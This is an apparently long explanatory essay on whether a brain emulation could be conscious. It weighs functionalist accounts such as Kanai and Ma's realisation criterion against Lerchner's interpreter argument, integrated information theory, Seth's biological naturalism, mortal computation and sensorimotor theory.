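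In 2022, the neuroscientists Albert Gidon, Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum published a thought experiment about living neurons. They imagine a device that records when every neuron in a person's brain fires during some experience, and later makes each neuron fire again at the same times. If the firing produces the experience, the person should have it again. Next, they imagine blocking the connections between the neurons. Because the device controls when each neuron fires, the firing doesn't change. Would the person still have the experience?

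Anyone who thinks the experience continues after the connections are blocked has to hold that neurons can produce an experience together without affecting one another. It is then hard to see why the neurons would need to be in the same head. Anyone who thinks the experience ends has to hold that the connections mattered even though they weren't making the neurons fire. Functionalists should say that it ends, because blocking the connections destroys the brain's causal organisation. They may even have to say that it ended as soon as the device took over, since from then on the neurons were no longer responding to one another.

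Unlike a recording, an emulation works out each neuron's next state from the current states of the others, so it would do something different if one of them changed. Defenders of emulation still need a criterion for when a machine has a brain's organisation, one that includes emulations but excludes rocks and recordings.

### Simulation, implementation, realisation and duplication

Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma propose such an account in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They distinguish four relations a machine can have to a brain or a computation.

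- A machine **simulates** a brain if an observer interprets its states as standing for the brain's states. Climate models simulate storms in this sense.
- It **implements** a computation if some mapping from its physical states to the computation's states preserves all the transitions. The mapping must work for every input and disturbance that the computation covers, and not only for one run.
- It **realises** a computation if, in addition, the states in the mapping are the machine's own. Physical conditions count as the same state because of what they do in the machine, and not because an observer has grouped them.
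- It **duplicates** a brain if it also reproduces the brain's physical make-up at the chosen level of detail.

Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on computation, it requires realisation; simulation isn't enough, and duplication isn't necessary. A machine can both simulate a brain and realise its organisation, so calling it a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious. They make a similar point about water. Simulated water won't wet the computer, but it may make a virtual body float inside a virtual world.

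They also give conditions for a set of states to be the machine's own. Physical processes must carry the machine from one state to the next, and interfering with a state must change later ones in a regular way. Renaming the states must make no difference. The present state and the input must together determine the next state, which is a version of the causal closure that Euan doubted brains have. Putnam's mapping for the rock fails because the groups it uses have no regular effects on one another.

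### A machine with two variables

Kanai and Ma illustrate their account with a very small machine. It has two internal variables, *x* and *y*, and an input *u*, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step it follows two rules:

next *x* = *y*

next *y* = *x* XOR *u*

XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The machine's output is the current value of *x*.

Suppose both variables start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0. The table shows four steps of the machine, then what happens if someone forces *y* to 0 at step 1 or holds *y* at 1 from step 1 onwards.

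| Step | Input | Undisturbed (*x*, *y*) | *y* forced to 0 at step 1 | *y* held at 1 from step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | – | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Left alone, the machine outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. Forcing *y* to 0 just once makes every later output 0. Four devices could all produce the undisturbed output but respond differently to interference.

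The *recurrent machine* has one register for *x* and one for *y*, and it overwrites both at every step. An engineer can force the *y* register to 0 or hold it at 1, and the outputs change as the table shows.

The *unfolded circuit* has no loop. Signals pass through it in one direction, and it has a separate component for each variable at each step (*x*₀, *y*₀, *x*₁, *y*₁ and so on), so no single component is *y* throughout. Forcing *y*₁ to 0 has the same effect as forcing the register to 0 at step 1. But to hold *y* at 1, the engineer may have to fix several components. Fixing *y*₁ at 1 changes nothing, because it was already 1. To get the outputs in the last column, the engineer must also fix *y*₂, and with other inputs might have to fix *y*₃ as well.

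The *lookup table* stores the right output for every possible series of inputs. If the first input had been 0, it would correctly have given 0 at every step. But no part of it does what *y* does. If an engineer changed the entry for the inputs 1, 0, the output at step 2 would change, but the outputs at steps 3 and 4 would stay the same, because they come from other entries.

The *recording* plays 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 whatever the input.

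So only the recurrent machine has the full organisation of the original. Kanai and Ma say that a theory on which recurrent loops matter for consciousness can treat the unfolded circuit differently, even though no test of inputs and outputs could distinguish the two. They don't claim that the recurrent machine's loop would matter.

An emulation on an ordinary computer is harder to classify. If the program keeps each neuron's voltage in one memory location and overwrites it at every step, engineers could change that number and watch the effects spread, just as they could with the register for *y*. But many programs write each new value to a new location, and operating systems move data around while a program is running. No fixed piece of hardware then corresponds to a particular neuron. A defender could say that the neuron corresponds to whichever memory cell the program is currently using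 for it, and that the computer keeps a record of which cell that is. This may well be enough, but someone would have to show it for an actual machine. Kanai and Ma say that a digital computer may or may not realise a brain's organisation, depending on how its hardware and software are organised.

### What the preservation theorem proves

Kanai and Ma state their main result as a theorem. Let *K*(*P*) be the causal organisation that a physical system *P* realises, and let *Q* be some property that matters for consciousness.

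1. Assume that *Q* depends only on organisation, so that *Q*(*P*) = *F*(*K*(*P*)) for some rule *F* that gives the same answer for any two systems with matching organisation.
2. Suppose that a machine *M* realises the organisation of a brain *B*, so that *K*(*M*) matches *K*(*B*).
3. Then *Q*(*M*) = *Q*(*B*).

The result would also cover intentionality if what a thought is about depended only on the same organisation. If part of the relevant organisation lies in the body or the surroundings, the machine has to include counterparts of those too.

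There is also an approximate version, which matters because no emulation will match a brain exactly. Suppose that when two systems differ slightly in organisation, their experiences differ by at most *L* times as much. Then if an emulation's organisation differs from the brain's by less than a small amount ε, its experiences differ by less than *L*ε. But no such *L* exists if arbitrarily small changes in organisation can abolish experience. Even if *L* exists, nobody knows how large it is or how to measure either kind of difference.

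Kanai and Ma admit that the theorem follows almost immediately from their definitions. They say the argument rests on the assumption that consciousness depends on this kind of organisation and on the definition of realisation. The theorem gives a biological theorist no reason to accept that assumption, but it shows that anyone who does accept it can't dismiss an emulation merely because it is a simulation.

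The definition of realisation also has to deal with Olympia. Kanai and Ma require that the parts responsible for what *would* happen also help to produce what *does* happen. In the recurrent machine, the register for *y* passes this test because the machine reads it and overwrites it at every step. Olympia's idle machinery fails. (They identify this machinery as the armature, but in Maudlin's story the armature does all the work and the attached computers are idle.)

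The test is unclear about whether idle parts count. Suppose the input to the recurrent machine is 0 throughout a run. The part of the circuit that would respond to an input of 1 then does nothing. If someone jams that part, the run is the same, but the machine's second rule changes from *x* XOR *u* to *x*. So either idle parts can matter, or even the unjammed machine was not realising XOR during that run. Kanai and Ma could reply that the circuit is a single component and is active at every step. But someone could equally call Olympia and its attachments a single component. The problem would also arise for real brains, because many neurons are silent during any given experience.

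### Does computation need an interpreter?

Alexander Lerchner thinks the search for a machine's own computational states is a mistake from the start. He works at Google DeepMind, but according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), he says his findings do not represent the company's views. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he argues roughly as follows.

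1. A machine computes only if some mapping connects its physical states with the states of an abstract computation.
2. Physics can produce stable states, such as a transistor that holds at 5 volts, but it doesn't sort them into a finite set of symbols.
3. Sorting them requires an agent who already has concepts, and concepts come from experience.
4. So computation depends on there already being a conscious agent.
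5. So computation can't be what produces consciousness.

He calls this agent the mapmaker. In his main example, a device goes through a fixed sequence of voltages. One person reads the sequence as a melody, another as the same melody backwards, and a third as stock prices. Nothing in the voltages makes one reading correct. Lerchner allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of its physical constitution, not because of the program it was running.

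Lerchner also argues that symbols have no effects of their own. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything feels pain, and it would do the same if the symbol meant nothing. This is true, but a neuron likewise fires because charged particles cross its membrane, not because of what its firing is about. If this shows that content does nothing in a computer, it seems to show the same for a brain. Lerchner holds that in a living creature the physical process and the experience are identical, so the experience does have effects. A functionalist can say the same about an emulation, and Lerchner would need another reason to rule that out.

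Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply to the main argument by distinguishing between labelling a device's states and intervening on them. People who disagree about whether the voltages are a melody or stock prices will still predict the same behaviour when someone disturbs the device. Unlike a label, a claim that two of the device's states affect each other can be wrong about the device, because disturbing one may leave the other unchanged.

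Suppose that a second observer of the two-variable machine calls every 0 a 1 and every 1 a 0. In this observer's notation, the next *y* is 1 when *x* and *u* are the same, so the machine computes the opposite of XOR. The logical function it computes therefore depends on the labels. But both observers agree that changing *y* changes the next *x*, and that changing *u* changes the next *y*. A functionalist needs only this pattern of effects, which would exist even if nobody had labelled the states.

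Lerchner anticipates this kind of reply. He says that picking out a physical state as a "readout" or "hidden state" already turns it into a symbol. This is convincing if it means that scientists have to choose how to describe a machine, but it doesn't follow that their choices create the causes and effects they describe.

Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner on different grounds. An organisation that a brain and a computer both realise is an abstract type, not identical to either of them. Bishop and Nasuto argue that somebody has to decide which physical systems belong to that type. But triangularity is also an abstract type, and a sail and a slice of pizza would both be triangular even if nobody had ever classified them.

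A harder problem for Ma and Kanai is how to group physical states. Suppose a device has two inputs, each at 0, 2.5 or 5 volts. It outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5, 0 if both are at 0, and 2.5 otherwise. If only 5 volts counts as "on", the output is on only when both inputs are on, so the device is an AND gate. If 2.5 volts also counts as "on", the output is on when at least one input is, so the device is an OR gate. These two descriptions differ in more than their labels, yet both correctly predict the effects of interfering with the device, and both seem to pass Ma and Kanai's tests.

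Kanai and Ma accept that a system can have several such groupings at different levels of detail, but they have no rule for choosing between them. They also leave open whether a system could be conscious at more than one level at once. If it could, an emulation might be conscious because one correct description of the computer matches the brain, even if other correct descriptions don't. But the same computer might then also have other experiences that nobody intended. IIT avoids this with a rule that picks out a single level, which its defenders usually apply to the computer's hardware.

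### What each side still owes

Ma and Kanai show that Lerchner's argument doesn't refute functionalism, because an organisation can exist without an interpreter. But they admit that their criteria don't answer the biological theorist. A simulation might respond to every interference in the right pattern and still lack some physical power of the thing it simulates, as simulated photosynthesis does. To show that an emulation would be conscious, its defenders still need evidence that experience depends on the pattern alone. Chalmers's replacement arguments are the main attempt to provide it, but a determined sceptic can still disagree. Defenders also need a way to choose the right level of detail, and they need to show that an ordinary computer, with its shared processor and shifting memory, realises the brain's organisation at that level.

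Lerchner says that we can rule out conscious software by understanding what computation is, without a complete theory of consciousness. That would be true if computation consisted only of labels. But a running emulation is also a physical process, and he accepts that some artificial physical processes could be conscious. To show that this one isn't, he has to say which physical dynamics produce experience and why a computer running an emulation lacks them. He says that self-maintenance and energy regulation in living systems seem closely tied to experience, but he doesn't argue that they are required. Bishop and Nasuto go further and hold that consciousness depends on metabolism, through which an organism keeps itself in existence and so has something at stake in what happens to it.

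## Could experience depend on living tissue or on the hardware itself?

Bishop and Nasuto's appeal to metabolism is one of several proposals about what an emulation might lack even if it copied every signal in the brain. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) think consciousness depends on a machine's circuits rather than on whether it is alive, so they expect a silicon brain with the right circuits to be conscious, but not an ordinary computer running a perfect emulation. A conscious emulation would need different hardware if IIT is right, and may have to be alive if the biological view is right.

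### How integrated information theory identifies a conscious system

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from five features that its supporters think every experience has: it exists for its subject, it is specific, it is a single whole, it has definite limits, and it has a structure. They then look for a physical counterpart to each feature. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version of the theory.

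The physical counterparts are all kinds of cause-effect power, the capacity to make a difference and to be affected. A conscious system must have this power over itself. To measure it, the theorist treats the system as a set of units, each on or off, and tabulates the probability of each next state given each present state. Ideally, the theorist builds this table by putting the system into each state and observing what follows.

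The theorist then considers every way of cutting the system into parts that can't affect one another, and works out how much information about the system's past and future each cut loses. The cut that loses the least determines the system's integrated information, written φₛ. If some cut loses nothing, φₛ is zero and the system isn't a single whole.

Two tiny machines show how this works. Each has two units and repeatedly counts from 0 to 3, lighting a lamp whenever it returns to 0.

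| Count | Units of machine A (*a*, *b*) | Units of machine B (*c*, *d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Machine A follows the rules next *a* = *b* and next *b* = NOT *a*, so each unit depends on the other. Machine B follows the rules next *c* = *c* XOR *d* and next *d* = NOT *d*. Here *d* affects *c*, but *c* never affects *d*, so cutting the path from *c* to *d* loses nothing and machine B as a whole has a φₛ of zero. Machine A has no such cut, so its φₛ is positive, even though the two machines' lamps flash in step.

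*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives a larger example, in which three devices count eight coins before opening a tollgate. They have the same outputs and even the same diagram of overall states, but different internal cause-effect structures. A critic might say that such machines differ only in how they encode each number. Defenders of IIT can answer that whether a unit is on, and which other units it affects, are physical facts. Many functionalists would agree that machines A and B have different internal organisations but doubt that such a difference decides whether a system has experiences.

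A brain contains many overlapping sets of neurons with some integrated information. According to IIT's exclusion rule, the set with the highest φₛ is conscious, and any set that overlaps it is not. Theorists call this set a complex and can then look for further complexes among the remaining neurons. The rule also applies to grain. The units might be single neurons over a millisecond, or groups of neurons over a longer time, but only the grain with the highest φₛ counts. A group can serve as a unit only if it is itself integrated.

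IIT identifies a complex's experience with its cause-effect structure. This structure consists of the causes and effects that each subset of the complex's units specifies in the complex's past and future, together with the overlaps among them. IIT identifies the amount of consciousness with Φ, a total calculated from all the structure's elements and overlaps.

Evidence from the brain gives the theory some support. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but people can be conscious without it. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to its modules having little effect on one another. During some seizures, neurons across large regions fire together and the person loses consciousness. They attribute this to the brain having few states available to it. But other theories of consciousness also offer explanations for facts like these, and none of the evidence comes from computers.

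IIT also implies an answer to Maudlin's puzzle about idle machinery, which is that jamming an idle part can change an experience. Marshall and colleagues say that a silent neuron still contributes to experience if it could have fired, but not if something has blocked it.

### A computer that simulates four units

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied IIT to a computer and the system it was simulating, the target. The target has four units, P, Q, R and S, and a rule for how each responds to the others. The computer has 117 units. Four hold the current states of the target's units, and other registers store the target's rules as a program. A multiplexer uses the current states to select the right entry from the program. Buffers hold the resulting new states until a clock lets them replace the old ones. The computer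 needs eight updates for every step of the target, but it reproduces the target's sequence of states indefinitely.

The target's four units form one complex, with a Φ that is high for so small a system. The computer as a whole has a φₛ of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. According to IIT, then, no part of the computer has the target's experience, assuming that a system of four units can have an experience at all.

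The team then changed the target to a system that follows Rule 110, in which each unit's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The new target had a very different cause-effect structure from the old one, but the computer's own structure remained simple and much the same when it ran the new program. What the computer was simulating had almost no effect on the experience that IIT would attribute to it.

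Marshall and colleagues report that grouping the computer's units doesn't recover the target's structure either. The groups that qualify as units under IIT don't line up with the parts of the simulation, and too much of the influence between parts passes through a few bottlenecks. This finding addresses the objection that examining single units is unfair because users of a computer think in terms of registers and programs.

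Findlay and colleagues argue that a larger computer of the same design would have the same problem, however much it could simulate. They conclude that a computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons in her brain, without reproducing her experience. They are extrapolating from a 117-unit computer, because nobody can calculate φₛ exactly for a real computer, let alone a brain. The extrapolation seems reasonable if IIT is true, because the argument depends on the computer's general design, but the calculation is not evidence for IIT itself.

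In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch compare simulating a brain to simulating a giant star, which does not bend space around the computer. They add that the computer itself is as real as a brain. Defenders of IIT accept that the computer has a causal organisation of its own, but argue that it is the wrong kind for consciousness. This makes their objection harder to answer than the usual one that simulated rain gets nothing wet.

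### Which parts of a computer are the right ones?

Kanai and Ma agree with defenders of IIT that the relevant structure must belong to the system itself and not to an observer's description. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, they argue that starting with a computer's hardware elements may already bring in an outside point of view. Engineers divide a computer into transistors and registers, but other units, such as a variable that combines the states of many elements, might better describe the system's own dynamics. They suggest that IIT could use such units, though they leave open which ones are right.

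IIT's defenders have a principled way to limit the choice of units. They require each unit to have integrated causal power of its own, which rules out building a unified whole from parts that lack unity. Functionalists can ask why experience should depend on that requirement. If a group of components reliably does everything to its neighbours that a neuron does, it is not obvious why the group's internal wiring should stop it from counting as a unit.

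The other disagreement is about the exclusion rule, which says a system can be conscious at only one grain. Kanai and Ma leave open whether a system could be conscious at several grains at once. If it could, a higher φₛ in the circuits would not rule out experience at the grain of the emulated neurons. They claim that the conclusion about emulation depends on the exclusion rule, not that they have refuted it.

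The case for exclusion looks weaker than IIT's supporters suggest. They start from the observation that an experience has definite limits. A person sees the left and right sides of her visual field together, for example, and doesn't also have a separate experience of the left side alone. But even if that is true, she can't tell by introspection whether some smaller or coarser system in her head has another experience. To rule that out, they rely on a general principle that, among competing candidates, what exists is what exists the most. Someone could accept everything IIT says about how experience feels and still reject that principle.

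In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Murray Shanahan uses variations on the neuron-replacement story to criticise the claim that brain simulations can't be conscious. Suppose each of Chalmers's replacement chips contains a tiny stored-program computer. The chip sends its neighbours exactly the signals the neuron would have sent, but it may be too fragmented internally to count as a unit under IIT. As the surgeons install more chips, the patient's complex could shrink or break up while she goes on describing the basketball game as before. A defender of IIT would have to say that her reports are no longer a guide to her experience.

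Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, proposes testing IIT on cases where most people are confident of the answer. The theory should imply that humans are conscious and that rocks and existing digital computers are not, or barely. He argued that under an earlier version of IIT, a large enough network of simple logic gates, wired so that every region has many links to the rest, could have more integrated information than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Supporters of IIT can reply that intuitions about networks of gates are weak evidence, but then they can't rely on the intuition that makes many people confident an ordinary computer isn't conscious.

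### Would brain-like hardware be enough?

Under integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness does not require carbon. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of the theory, reports that Tononi and Koch expect a neuromorphic device, a machine whose electronic parts connect and behave like neurons, to be conscious. They deny that a brain emulation on a conventional computer would be, even if it were equivalent to a human.

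Under IIT, the same scan could therefore produce a conscious emulation on one machine but not on another. If the hardware had a separate physical part for each neuron, linked directly to the parts for its neighbours, the emulation might have the original person's experience. If someone then moved the program to an ordinary data centre, the emulation would report that nothing had changed, but its experience would be gone. On this view, people who hope to live on as software would need a particular kind of machine as well as a faithful program.

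Nobody has shown that any existing neuromorphic machine would qualify. Marshall and colleagues propose modeling one while it simulates a small target, and they mention the BrainScaleS machines as a platform for this. They say the hardware might have hardly any integrated structure, a rich structure unrelated to what it is simulating, or one that resembles the target's. The second outcome would be especially strange for an emulation, which might have vivid experiences unrelated to the life it reported. φₛ is also harder to compute for neuromorphic hardware than for an ordinary computer, because the bottlenecks that prevent integration in an ordinary computer also simplify the calculation.

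### Seth's argument from prediction to life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks the hardware question involves more than wiring. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He distinguishes several things consciousness might depend on, and they have different implications for an emulation.

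| What consciousness might depend on | Example | Could an emulation on an ordinary computer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, whatever carries it out | Making information available across the brain | Yes |
| Computation that only some materials can carry out | "Mortal" computation, tied to one piece of hardware | It could approximate it, which might not be enough |
| Functions that are not computations | Continuous electrical fields, exact timing | It could model them, but other hardware might really have them |
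| Living material | Metabolism, cells that rebuild themselves | Only by being, in some sense, alive |

Seth is drawn to the last possibility. His main argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People perceive the world through the brain's predictions about its sensory signals, which those signals correct.
2. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body. It uses these predictions mainly for control, treating them as targets and acting to meet them.
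3. This explains why emotions feel good or bad, whereas vision presents objects in space.
4. Regulation continues all the way down, since every neuron also has to keep itself alive, and doing so affects when it fires.
5. So no clear boundary separates the processes behind experience from the living material that carries them out.

For step 4, Seth cites work by Chintaluri and Vogels suggesting that some apparently spontaneous firing protects neurons from a build-up of harmful chemicals. He also contrasts a car factory, which makes cars, with a cell, which constantly makes its own parts and the boundary around them. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. Seth thinks what such a system does can't be separated from what it is.

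He connects prediction with life through the free energy principle, a theory of how living things resist falling into disorder. It uses a quantity called variational free energy:

*F* = −log *p*(*s*) + *D*

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of the organism's sensory signals *s* under its model of the world, so −log *p*(*s*) measures how surprising they are. *D* measures how far the organism's estimate of what caused the signals is from the best possible estimate. Since *D* can't be negative, *F* is never less than the surprise. An organism that keeps *F* low will tend to receive the signals it expects, such as those of a normal body temperature, and so will tend to stay alive.

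Living things also depend on thermodynamic free energy, the energy available to do work, which they obtain through metabolism. Seth suggests that metabolism and perception may reduce free energy in the same physical sense, not just in similar equations. If so, keeping a cell alive and producing a perception are versions of the same process. He acknowledges that researchers dispute both what this equivalence means and the larger claims made for the free energy principle.

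The equivalence matters for emulation because a computer can easily calculate *F* and adjust its predictions to reduce it, but doing so does nothing to keep the computer in existence. Physicists use the same equation for a weight on a spring and for an electric circuit, even though a circuit doesn't need a spring. Similarly, if shared mathematics were the only link between perception and metabolism, the theory would give no reason to think that experience needs metabolism.

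Step 3 is Seth's best reason for thinking that regulation matters to experience as well as survival. But it explains only the role of fear or hunger in controlling the body, and an emulation could include that role. Engineers could model the heart, the hormones and the brain circuits that respond to them, with the same targets and urgent corrections. Seth can reply that the computer's survival would not depend on this regulation. If someone stopped the simulated heart, the program would calculate the death of a simulated body, but the computer would keep running undamaged.

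That reply is hard to apply to people. A patient can be awake and frightened while machines do the work of her heart and lungs. Her brain no longer keeps her blood supplied with oxygen, but its cells still maintain themselves, so a defender of Seth could say that the cells' self-maintenance is what matters. But the connection with feeling is weakest at the level of cells, because it isn't clear why a brain cell's repair of its membrane should contribute to fear when liver cells repair theirs too.

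Seth distinguishes two versions of his conclusion. The weaker version, that we can understand human experience only in light of our nature as living things, is easier to defend and leaves open whether an emulation could have such experience. The stronger version, that experience depends on living material, would rule out experience in an emulation on any ordinary computer. It wouldn't rule out experience in every artefact, since Seth allows that a non-carbon system might be alive in the relevant sense. A robot that had to find energy and protect its structure would really regulate itself, but it would not produce itself. Seth says his case is not watertight and may be entirely wrong.

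### Metabolism, rhythms and fields

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith also doubts that chips could replace neurons without changing anything. According to Seth, he argues that metabolism, electromagnetic fields and exact timing affect neural activity, so a brain with non-living parts would behave differently. Like Cao's, this is an objection to the surgery, and it might not apply to an emulation that modelled these effects well enough.

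But Godfrey-Smith also gives weight to the brain's large-scale electrical rhythms, which are physical patterns that spread through whole regions of tissue and affect the cells there. An ordinary computer would represent these rhythms as series of numbers, and no wave of the same shape would pass through its chips. If experience consists in the physical pattern, an emulation on such a computer could calculate the pattern perfectly without having the experience.

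Electromagnetic field theorists go further and claim that the brain's field is itself the physical basis of experience. The idea attracts them partly because a field is spread out and continuous, as experience seems to be, whereas neurons are separate cells. The biochemist Nick Lane argues that mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, produce fields that may affect how neurons fire, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that generate those fields. If he is right about anaesthetics, animals need these processes to be conscious, but this could be either because the processes are part of experience or because neurons can't work normally without them.

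Functionalists can put a dilemma to anyone who identifies experience with a field. If the field affects neurons, a faithful emulation will include those effects and will describe its experience just as the original person would. If the field affects nothing, experience has never caused anyone's description of it.

Field theorists should accept that the field affects neurons. They can then say that experience, as a field, makes the living person talk about her pain, while a number in memory makes the emulation use the same words. The dilemma therefore doesn't refute them, but it does show that the emulation's words couldn't reveal whether the field was missing.

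Arvan and Maley argue that the important difference between brains and digital computers is how they represent quantities. In an analog system, a larger physical quantity stands for a larger value, as a higher column of mercury stands for a higher temperature. Many neurons work roughly this way. As a sound gets louder, they fire faster, and the sound seems louder too. Digital machines use codes, so nothing in the hardware simply grows with the loudness. In a four-digit binary code, for example, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so the number of ones falls from three to one as the value rises by one.

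Their argument assumes a form of panpsychism, the view that experience or its ingredients exist in the basic constituents of matter. A brain might combine those ingredients into one coherent experience by smoothly increasing and decreasing physical quantities, whereas a digital code would scramble them. If so, an emulation could model the firing rates exactly but would still need analog hardware to have the right experience. The argument is much weaker for someone who isn't a panpsychist, because the number stored in the computer rises with the loudness, and each emulated neuron responds to that number's value rather than to how many ones its binary form contains.

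### Can a mortal mind be uploaded?

Another argument comes from computer science, where Geoffrey Hinton introduced the idea of mortal computation in 2022. Ordinary software is immortal in the sense that if one machine breaks, the same program can run on another. This requires extra energy, because the hardware has to keep every 0 and 1 reliable. A machine could save energy by learning to use the peculiarities of its own parts, but what it learned would be useless on any other machine and would be lost when the original broke.

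Brains are very energy-efficient, so Seth suggests that if they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal, meaning they can't be separated from the hardware that runs them. This seems to undermine the hope of uploading a mind.

An experiment by Adrian Thompson shows what mortal computation might look like. He used a process modelled on evolution to design circuits on reprogrammable chips. Some of the designs depended on where components sat relative to the chip's power supply, and others worked only near a particular room temperature. Copying only the circuit diagram would have left out these physical dependencies.

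But an engineer could, in principle, measure the layout and temperature of one of these chips and simulate its behaviour on another computer. The simulation would use more energy than the chip, but that wouldn't make it inaccurate. Similarly, a brain's reliance on its own peculiarities is a reason to expect that emulators will have to scan it in great detail, but not a reason to think the emulation couldn't be faithful.

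To reach a conclusion about experience, the argument also needs the claim that how the brain computes matters, not just what it computes. Kleiner argues that if consciousness is a matter of computation, the relevant computations must be mortal, so ordinary digital systems can't be conscious. But Seth points out that, on the same premise, a good enough digital simulation of a mortal computation ought to be conscious too. One could reply that the simulation gets the same results through a different computation. That reply would still need to explain why the difference matters to experience, and the brain's low energy use doesn't explain it.

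Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru call their position biological computationalism. They hold that brains compute, but in an unusual way. Brains mix discrete events such as spikes with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry, processes at different scales constantly shape one another, and the need to save energy influences how the whole system works. They think consciousness may need a physical system that computes this way, though the system might not have to be biological. An ordinary computer could only approximate such a system's behaviour.

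Seth describes new statistical measures that could help show how far a brain's scales can be separated. But even if the scales turned out to be thoroughly entangled, researchers would still not know whether a fully detailed emulation felt anything, because Milinkovic and Aru's three features describe how a brain computes, not why computing that way should produce experience.

### What would each side have to explain?

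Ned Block has recently argued that consciousness might require the particular electrochemical mechanisms that neurons use to carry out computations, such as flows of charged particles across membranes. He distinguishes these biological realisers from the computational roles they fill. He says researchers have neglected this possibility, which lies between vague appeals to life and the view that computation alone is enough. Everyone we know to be conscious has both the roles and the realisers, so ordinary human cases can't show which is necessary.

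Block points out that evidence about roles and evidence about realisers can support different conclusions. A simple animal may have the right realisers without doing sophisticated computation, while a machine may do the computation without the realisers. People who emphasise roles will tend to think the machine is the more likely of the two to be conscious, and people who emphasise realisers will tend to choose the animal. An emulation is the extreme case, since it would have all of a human brain's computational roles and none of its biological realisers. Modelling the charged particles wouldn't help if experience requires the particles themselves. Block's argument makes it a serious possibility that experience depends on the realisers, but doesn't identify what they contribute to it.

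Kanai and Ma's demand that critics identify what is missing applies here too. They argue that the difference in material is not decisive if another material could play the role of metabolism or membranes in consciousness. If no other material could, they accept that an emulation would fail.

The biological theorist can fairly object that part of this challenge assumes functionalism, because it requires every relevant property to have a role that some other material might fill. Digestion requires real food, and Seth suggests that experience might involve living material in a similar way. But this comparison needs further support, as the one with simulated rain did, because we know what food contributes to digestion but not what living material would contribute to experience.

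Functionalism also leaves part of consciousness unexplained. *Does neural computation feel like something?* notes that it remains unclear why some levels of the brain's computation feel like something while others do not. Functionalists can propose distinguishing features, such as making information widely available or representing one's own mental states. These proposals give an account of which processes are conscious, but they don't explain why such an organisation is enough for experience, whatever the material.

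The unconscious parts of the brain are also a problem for the biological view. The cerebellum consists of living neurons, with membranes, mitochondria and metabolism, and they keep working in dreamless sleep. So living tissue is not enough for experience, and the conscious parts of a living brain probably differ from the rest in how they are organised or what they are doing. A biological theorist can accept this and still hold that experience needs both the right organisation and the right material. Comparing parts of a brain can't test that combined view, because all of them are alive.

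## Does experience need a body and a world to act in?

Every brain we know to be conscious is part of a body, which feeds it, sends it signals and carries out its commands. Few people doubt that the body affects experience, but the claim that experience needs a body could mean any of three things.

1. The developmental claim: a brain must grow up in a body, and deal with the world through it, before it can support experience.
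2. The causal claim: at each moment, a brain needs signals and supplies from a body to go on producing experience.
3. The constitutive claim: the body, or its dealings with the world, is part of what experience consists in. Without them there would be no experience, or a different one, even if the brain did exactly the same things.

An emulation could satisfy the developmental claim because the scan would capture how growing up in a body had shaped the brain. It could satisfy the causal claim if engineers supplied the right signals. Only the constitutive claim could rule out experience in an emulation that received all the right signals but had no body. It is also the only one of these claims that contradicts the premise that what happens in a person's brain determines what the person experiences.

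### Seeing as a way of acting

Nerves from the eye and the ear both carry electrical impulses, and nothing about an impulse marks it as visual or auditory. Why activity in one nerve leads to seeing and activity in the other to hearing is therefore a puzzle. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) argue that the difference lies in how the signals change when the perceiver moves. They call the rules governing these changes sensorimotor contingencies.

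O'Regan and Noë imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the *Titanic* when a sea monster scrambles the control cable. The engineers no longer know which display shows the cameras or which lever moves the robot arm, but they can find out by pulling each lever and watching how the displays change. O'Regan and Noë think the brain is in a similar position with its nerves.

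When someone turns her eyes, the image on each retina shifts and distorts. The image expands as she walks forward and disappears when she blinks. Blinking doesn't change sounds, but turning her head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other, and walking towards a sound makes it louder without raising its pitch. She sees only the front of a cup, from a distance, whereas her hand can close around it.

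The rules can also reveal an object's shape. If an eye moves along a very long straight line, the line keeps stimulating the same receptors, so the activity it causes in the brain stays the same. This would be true even if the fibres of the optic nerve were tangled. A brain could therefore detect straightness from the effects of movement, however it encoded the image.

O'Regan and Noë conclude that seeing is a way of exploring the world, and that it occurs when an organism has mastered the rules for how its sensory input changes as it moves. On their view, activating an inner picture of the scene does not produce the experience of seeing.

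The theory gives a better account of why seeing differs from hearing than of why either involves any experience. A robot with a camera could also use the rules to find its way around. The theory's consequences for emulation depend on what "mastery" means. If mastery is a skill stored in the brain, a faithful emulation will have it. If experience also requires using the skill on real objects, dreams are a problem for the theory, because a dreamer seems to see a street that isn't there.

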